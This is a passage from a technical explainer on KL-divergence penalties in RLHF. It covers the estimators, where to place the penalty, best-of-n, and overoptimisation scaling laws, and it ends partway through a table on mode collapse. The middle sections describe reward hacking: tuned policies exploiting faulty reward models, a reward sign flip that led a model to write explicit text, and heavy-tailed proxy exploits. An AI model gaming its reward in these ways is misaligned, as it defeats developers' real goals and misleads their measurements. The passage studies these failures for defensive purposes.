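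Schulman concluded that k3 looks strictly better than k2, but its advantage over k1 depends on the two models being close. If the base model assigns an output a far higher probability than the policy does, both $r$ and k3 are very large. In the two-output example, k3 already varies slightly more than k1.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports a much worse case. They tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and applied the estimators to whole outputs from 512 prompts. With one output per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The policy occasionally wrote a negative review to which the base model assigned a far higher probability than the policy did, which made $r$ enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the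 low average to numerical instability, although samples that miss the rarest and largest values would also lower it.

Tuning programs usually compute k3 for each token and add up the results, which keeps the ratios smaller than multiplying them together across the whole output. Amini and colleagues propose a different improvement, which is to compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled output, by summing over the vocabulary, and then add up the positions. The result is never negative and has the right average, and its standard deviation was 0.11 instead of 0.16. This method needs the full next-token distributions, whereas k1 needs only the probabilities of the sampled token.

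All these estimates assume that the outputs were sampled from the policy whose probabilities the program uses. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 does not estimate the KL in either direction when it is computed on tokens from any other source. The assumption fails if the outputs come from an older copy of the policy, or if they are sampled at temperature 0.6 but the program computes their probabilities at temperature 1.

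### In the reward or in the loss

Developers who use KL as a penalty can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, the function that training minimises. With the estimate in the reward, the program subtracts it from each output's score as a fixed number, which makes outputs with high estimates less likely. With the estimate in the loss, the program calculates how each sampled output's estimate changes with the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Early RLHF put k1 in the reward, while GRPO popularised k3 in the loss.

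An estimator that is correct on average can still move the weights in the wrong direction. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each output and how often the policy produces that output. Putting the estimate in the loss accounts only for the first effect, and putting it in the reward accounts only for the second.

The two-output example makes the difference concrete. Let $s$ be the policy's probability of A, currently 0.9. The KL rises with $s$ at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so a correct penalty pushes $s$ down towards the base model's 0.5. The table gives the average rate that each option produces in this example, along with what Shah and colleagues observed when they tuned real models:

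| Estimator and position | Average rate (correct: 2.20) | Training of real models |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the rate is 1.11 when the policy draws A and −10 when it draws B. These average to zero over the policy's draws, so the penalty only adds noise. Shah and colleagues prove that this holds for language models in general, so putting k1 in the loss gives no working KL penalty, whatever the value of beta.

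Using k3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The program subtracts 2.39 from the score of B and only 0.14 from that of A, so B becomes even rarer, although the policy already produces it too rarely. For B, k1 is −1.61, so subtracting it raises the score. Negative samples like this look odd in a training log, but they let k1 pull the policy back towards outputs it produces too rarely. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise caused the collapses they saw with k3 in the reward. The push away from the base model could well be part of the reason.

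With k3 in the loss, 4.44 is the correct rate for the forward KL. This matches Shah and colleagues' derivation, in which this setting minimises the forward KL at each token, on texts the policy has written. A GRPO run with k3 in the loss therefore has a working penalty, but it differs from the one in its stated objective. Putting k3 in both places gives 4.44 − 2.25, or 2.20 using the unrounded values, which is correct again.

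Shah and colleagues tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics problems with beta between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, three of the four Llama runs were unstable. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every beta. Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better results. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher.

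The case against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward is strong because the mathematics and the training runs both support it. The ranking of the two stable options is less certain because it rests mainly on two models of similar size, and Shah and colleagues could not explain the gap from the other quantities they measured. They did see the same ranking when Qwen trained on outputs from older copies of the policy, as is common in large runs, although no option estimates the KL's effect correctly in that setting.

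### The least KL needed to change a probability

A KL figure is easier to interpret alongside the size of the change it could pay for. Suppose an event has probability $p$ under the base model and $q$ under the policy. The event can be any property of an output, such as containing a certain word or giving the correct answer. For an output with the property, the policy's probability is $q$ times its probability among such outputs, and the base model's is $p$ times the same kind of share. The log-ratio therefore splits into $\ln(q/p)$ and a part that compares the two models only within the group. Outputs without the property split in the same way, with $1-q$ and $1-p$. Averaging over the policy gives:

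$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\, K_{\text{with}} + (1-q)\, K_{\text{without}}$$

Here $K_{\text{with}}$ and $K_{\text{without}}$ are the KL divergences within each group. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the policy keeps the base model's proportions inside each group. The least KL that can move the probability from $p$ to $q$ is therefore:

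$$\text{KL}_{\min} = q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the event becomes certain, $q$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $\ln(1/p)$. Raising an event from 1% to certainty costs at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The table gives the least cost, in nats per output, for several changes:

| Probability under the base model | Raised to 50% | Raised to 90% | Raised to certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
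| 50% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 7.96 | 9.21 |

In the earlier multiplication example, the share of correct answers rose from one in twenty to nineteen in twenty, which requires a KL divergence of at least 2.65 nats. The formula doesn't include the output's length or quality, so the same increase in the share of a wrong answer would require the same minimum. The actual divergence is usually higher because a real policy usually changes other things about its outputs as well.

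### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It changes no weights, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution from ordinary draws, so they have a KL from the base model. Researchers often use it as a comparison for tuned policies, with this formula for its KL:

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.835 nats. For $n = 1{,}000$, it is 5.91 nats, so the KL grows slowly with the number of draws.

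The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by reward and giving each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ draws lands below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$. The log-ratio of the two densities is $\ln n + (n-1) \ln u$. Over best-of-n outputs, $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

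Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The derivation treats every percentile as a different output, but an output with a probability of 0.5 covers half the percentiles. Best-of-n favours the higher percentiles in that half, and the formula includes this preference in the KL even though the text is the same throughout. The true KL leaves out these differences within an output. As in the least-KL derivation, they can't be negative, so the true KL is at most the value of the formula.

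Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value for a model that always returns the better output. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 draws and keeps growing with $n$.

For long outputs, the bound is usually close to the true KL divergence, because the same text rarely comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the gap for 16 draws is below 0.0005 nats. For multiple-choice answers or short names, the formula can greatly overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the base model.

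### Averages over prompts and the zero point

Each KL figure so far has been for one prompt, but the figure in a training log is usually an average over many. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the base model on 990 of 1,000 prompts, and on the other ten always produces a kind of output that the base model produced 1% of the time. Its average KL can be as low as 0.046 nats, the same as for a policy with a KL of 0.046 nats on every prompt.

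Logging the KL of each prompt separately would reveal the difference, but those estimates are much noisier. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of 0.16 was for an average over 512 prompts. An estimate from a single output would probably have a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, so a developer needs many outputs per prompt to tell a real change from noise. The k3 estimates on whole outputs were especially noisy for neutral and negative prompts, which the base model often continued with the kind of review that tuning had made rare.

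KL counts only differences from the base model, so the 6.76 nats that Amini and colleagues measured exclude what their GPT-2 had already learned from earlier training on film reviews. KL also excludes faults that the policy shares with the base model. If the base model flatters users, flattering them in exactly the same way adds nothing to the policy's KL.

Some developers replace the base model with a recent checkpoint during a run, which resets the KL to zero. The KL values from before and after a reset don't generally add up to the KL from the original model. Suppose the original model gives two outputs probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the checkpoint gives them (0.9, 0.1), and the final policy gives them (0.99, 0.01). The KL is 0.37 nats for the first stage and 0.07 for the second, which sum to 0.44, but the final policy's KL from the original model is 0.64 nats. To track drift over the whole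 run, developers need to keep the original model and measure against it.

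## How does a KL penalty restrain reward hacking, and when does it fail?

A KL penalty lowers the reward for outputs that the policy produces more often than the base model does. An exploit that is rare in the base model's outputs therefore becomes common only if it scores well above ordinary outputs. Whether the penalty protects the developers' real goal depends on which outputs the reward model scores wrongly.

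### From sequence models to RLHF

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). Their prior was a model that had learned to imitate existing sequences, and they trained a new model to maximise its expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus its KL from the prior. Multiplying by $c$ and calling it $\beta$ gives the objective that Wang and colleagues describe as standard for RLHF:

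$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b)$$

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective to tune GPT-2 with a reward model trained on people's choices among four outputs. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it encourages variety, it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and, in tasks where people judged only the style of a story's continuation, it kept the text coherent and on topic.

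A coding error that reversed the sign of the reward showed the limits of this protection. The KL penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language, so the text stayed fluent. But raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, and with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

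### Steering towards a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a program adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

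The clip function limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 9, the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. At 13 nats, the function cuts the error from 0.3 to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. This is the most it can change in one step, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 steps.

The controller that adapts the KL coefficient can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which the coefficient started at 0.05. The reward began to drop partway through because the policy had already moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward.

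Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations of about 24 tokens. People preferred the tuned model's text to that of the base model, GPT-2 further trained on books, in 86% and 88% of comparisons respectively. These targets allow the model to change a lot. By the least-KL formula, 10 nats is enough for the tuned model to always produce a kind of output that the base model produces once in 22,000 samples.

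### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, take the base model's probability of every output, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{b(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} b(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/b) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives:

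$$J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi^*}{b} - \ln \frac{\pi}{b}\right] + \beta \ln Z = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy doesn't affect $\beta \ln Z$, and the KL from $\pi^*$ is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the base model gives outputs A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A's reward is higher by 1. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy makes A $e$ times as likely as B, so A's probability is 0.73. At $\beta = 0.1$, A is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, and B's probability is close to zero.

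The formula also shows when an exploit takes over. Suppose the base model writes it with probability $p$, and its reward is higher than that of all other outputs by the same margin. It makes up half of the best policy's outputs when the margin is $\beta \ln((1-p)/p)$, which gives these values:

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Exploit at 1 in 1,000 | Exploit at 1 in a million | Exploit at 1 in a trillion |
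|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 over the base model's outputs, and used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.03$ for two summarisation tasks. At 0.03, an exploit that the base model produces with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ needs a reward lead of only 0.41 standard deviations to offset the penalty. Rarity gives little protection because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

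A real run may never reach this solution. On a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy's reward by drawing many outputs from the base model and reweighting them. The tuned policy was still well short of that reward after two million training outputs, though more training closed most of the gap. A policy also can't learn to repeat an exploit it never samples, so stopping early gives some protection that the formula leaves out.

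### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence. Since $J$ equals a constant minus $\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, training amounts to variational inference, which fits an adjustable distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute directly.

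On this reading, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces only a modest update. With no penalty, the prior has no effect, and the best policy generates only the outputs with the highest reward, however unlikely they are under the base model.

This explains why penalised policies tend to keep the base model's fluency and knowledge. The penalty doesn't make the reward more accurate, though. If a reward model overrates invented citations, the correct Bayesian update on its scores makes invented citations more likely.

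### How the true score changes as KL grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a proxy affects the quality it is meant to measure. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against each proxy, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

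The base models were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Most experiments used a version with 1.2 billion parameters. The team used either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and applied a KL penalty in only one experiment. They set the base model's average gold score to 0.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". With a small proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on a single prompt are noisy, though, and best-of-30,000 picked a decent answer about potholes.

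Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves in $d$, the square root of the KL from the base model in nats. They called the fitted constants alpha and beta, but here they are $a$ and $c$ to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c \ln d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both curves, $a$ measures the early gains and $c$ measures how quickly they diminish.

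Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2cd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2c)$. For reinforcement learning, it is $a - c \ln d - c$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/c - 1}$. Squaring $d$ gives the KL. The text of the paper doesn't list the fitted constants, so the ratios in this table are only examples:

| Method | Ratio $a/c$ | KL at the peak (nats) | KL where the whole gain is lost (nats) |
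|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 4 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 6 | 9.0 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 55 | 403 |

The best-of-n curve loses all its gain at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times. In reinforcement learning, the peak's position is very sensitive to the curve's constants: raising their ratio from 2 to 3 moves the peak from 7 nats to 55. A KL that was safe in one project is therefore a poor guide for another with a different reward model.

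Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and the curve then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the base model, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and stayed useful through more optimization. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

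Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can move far from the base model in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can transform its behaviour.

### What adding the penalty changed

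Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, but a stronger penalty raised the proxy score and so widened the gap between the two. A stronger penalty also made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping it early would.

The higher proxy score follows from the objective. The penalised solution $\pi^*$ maximises $J$, so no policy with the same KL can have a higher *proxy* reward, since it would then also have a higher $J$. The derivation does not involve the true reward.

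*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but it relies on the same experiment by Gao and colleagues. They warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, which slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt that the penalty produces better outputs for the same amount of KL.

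Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any proxy gain is then real and half is noise, so the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the length at which they stop being useful.

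### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between KL and quality, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

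Lambert describes a different design, used by Anthropic. The company split its preference data in half and trained a reward model with 52 billion parameters on each half. It then tuned a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. If the scores move apart as the KL grows, the policy is exploiting faults found only in the reward model it was tuned against. The comparison doesn't reveal faults that both models share.

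*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses newer and larger models to study how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranges from 600 to 300,000.

They also derived a limit for an idealised case in which the true rewards of outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of the base model can improve the average true reward by at most:

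$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that any given output is relevant to the prompt. The limit has two parts because the KL divergence and the amount of data each restrict the gain. A policy within $K$ nats of the base model can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains the square root in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs and give no information about the rest, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ above average.

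The useful KL therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data. If every output is relevant, so that $p = 1$, the data term is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Using 500 times as much data less than doubles the useful KL and raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

In the experiments, the peak gold score rose with the square root of $\ln M$, as predicted. When the labels had no noise, this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation, far more than a straight line in $M$ did. But for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

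Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n up to 8,192 draws and the formula for $\pi^*$, which they applied by reweighting sampled outputs. They didn't train a policy, so it's still unknown whether reinforcement learning on current models follows the same rule. Their idealised model predicts that gains level off rather than fall, because its proxy makes the best possible use of the data, whereas real reward models can be confidently wrong.

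### Heavy-tailed errors

A more basic objection is that a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen when the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a KL near zero and no more true value than the base model.

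Their construction uses a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of all outputs with a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is now the desired gain. The outputs above the threshold keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base model, and so do those below it. Since a share $c/t$ of the outputs now scores above $t$, the average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. By the least-KL formula, the main term of the KL is $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the high-scoring outputs have become more common.

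The table gives the KL for a gain of at least about 10. The base model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above $t$ after tuning | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

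With the heavy tail, the KL needed for the same gain approaches zero as the threshold rises, while with the light tail it stays near 10 nats. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the $\sqrt{2K}$ limit means a gain of 10 requires at least 50 nats.

A policy this close to the base model can't be much better on any measure with a light-tailed distribution. If true quality is normally distributed, its average can rise by at most 0.07 standard deviations at a KL of 0.0024 nats. The proxy reward in the second row has risen by 10 or more, even though 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are ordinary. A developer who watched only the reward and the KL would wrongly conclude that the run had gone very well.

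Reinforcement learning would struggle to find these policies. In the first row, the base model writes an output above the threshold once in a billion draws, and Ziegler and colleagues' runs sampled only two million outputs. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. They worry more about runs that hold the KL at a fixed target, as the adaptive controller does. A policy trained this way can raise its average reward by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary outputs get worse. Their argument for this is informal, whereas they prove that the low-KL policies exist.

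### When errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues prove a much more favourable result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Under these conditions, strong optimisation is safe in the long run, because outputs with extreme scores are also likely to be very good.

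Independence is a strong assumption, and a proxy that is only right on average can still fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality returns to 0 as selection favors ever higher scores. By direct calculation it approaches 1, but in either case it stops growing.

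To see which case applies in practice, researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 ordinary outputs from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences to which Starling gave unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In the heavy-tailed construction, by contrast, a large gain in reward requires almost no KL.

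The evidence suggests catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two reward models. But the search may have missed higher rewards, and the results are weak evidence about other kinds of reward, such as a trading system's profits. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence between error and quality, although OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

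A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail problem. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no rare output can raise the average very far. An ordinary exploit can still take over, because the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of an output with reward 1 over one with reward 0 by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Clipping rewards to a fixed range can also remove information that matters. For example, a trading system would receive the same reward for a bad loss and a ruinous one if both fell below the lower limit.

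### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

KL grows only with the logarithm of how much more common an output has become, which is why the construction works. *Chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, b) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence from the base model is about 100,000 in the first row, 10 million in the second and a billion in the third, even though the policies are almost identical to the base model by KL.

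Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use it in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ on the base policy's behaviour. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\, \chi^2}\right)$$

The proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error, where $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy and the error is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy. Tuning can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain and dividing by $r$ gives a lower bound on the true gain. With a correlation of 0.8,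 a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

Their theorem covers sequences of actions, so its divergence compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. In one of their examples, a policy for controlling traffic learns to stop cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. The penalty discourages such rare combinations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty. Developers have to estimate $r$ because they can't observe the true reward directly.

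Replacing $\beta\,\text{KL}$ with a constant times $\chi^2$ also changes the best policy. An output's probability relative to the base model then rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially, and can fall to zero. Suppose each penalty is set so that a reward of 1 for correct answers raises their frequency from 5% to 95%. On another prompt, the base model writes an exploit once in a million samples, and its reward is 2 higher than every other output's. The best policy writes the exploit 11.5% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.004% of the time under the $\chi^2$ penalty. The drawback is that the $\chi^2$ penalty would hold back a good answer with the same rarity and reward just as much.

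Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of the method. Their main result bounds how much data the new method needs. The bound depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy that training might produce.

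Despite both guarantees, the earlier construction can also make a chi-squared penalty fail if the error's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. With a tail of $1/t^{1.5}$ instead of $1/t^3$, the chi-squared divergence for a gain of 10 is roughly $100/\sqrt{t}$, which also shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is also very loose for whole outputs at ordinary KL values. Chi-squared is at least $e^{\text{KL}} - 1$, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment, chi-squared is at least 22,000. If each output counts as a single action and the correlation is 0.8, the bound guarantees no improvement until the proxy reward has risen by more than 89 standard deviations.

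## What do the three metrics show when a tuning run collapses?

In the best-documented collapses, self-BLEU rose sharply, and so did KL divergence where researchers measured it. Distinct-n fell when individual outputs looped or when researchers computed it over several outputs for the same prompt. But a policy that gives the same fluent sentence as every output can have a perfect Distinct-n when each output is scored separately. Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from models much weaker than today's.

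### All three metrics on GPT-2

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman tracked all three metrics while tuning the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to write text that meets a condition. In nine of their 17 experiments, the text had to contain a particular word, such as "Paris" or "Wikileaks". In four, it had to contain a word from a list on a topic such as politics, and in the other four, a classifier had to assign it to a class such as "very positive". The reward was 1 if the text met the condition and 0 if it didn't.

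Khalifa and colleagues point out that a policy can trivially get a perfect score on such a reward by generating one suitable sentence over and over. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this kind of collapse as a separate problem from a badly chosen reward.

Khalifa and colleagues compared four training methods:

- Plain reinforcement learning maximised the reward, with nothing to keep the policy near GPT-2.
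- A likelihood-weighted version multiplied the reward by the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the text.
- A KL-penalised baseline followed Ziegler and colleagues, with a controller that aimed for 6 nats.
- Their own method, generation with distributional control (GDC), tried to match GPT-2's distribution restricted to texts that meet the condition.

Of the policies that always meet the condition, GDC targets the one with the least KL from the base model. GPT-2 wrote "US" in about 7 texts per 1,000 and "amusing" in about 6 per 100,000, so the targets for these words have KLs of 5.0 and 9.7 nats. Any further KL is drift that the task doesn't require.

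Every ten updates, the team generated 2,048 texts to measure diversity and another 2,048 to estimate KL. They computed Distinct-n within each text and self-BLEU across the set. Averaged over the 17 experiments, plain reinforcement learning reached its maximum reward very early, with a very large KL, a low distinct-1 and a very high self-BLEU. The likelihood-weighted version had the highest self-BLEU. The KL-penalised baseline reached a slightly higher reward than GDC, but its outputs were less varied and its training was much less stable. GDC had the lowest KL and the best diversity overall, though some of its texts still failed the condition when training stopped.

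The team also counted exact copies among 10,000 texts from each policy in the "very positive" experiment. The table shows some of these texts, cut to 15 tokens, with distinct-1 calculated for the words shown:

| Method | Text | Copies in 10,000 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality | 1 | 0.63 |
| Likelihood-weighted | Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs! | 10,000 | 1.0 |
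| KL-penalised | Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs! | 4,418 | 1.0 |
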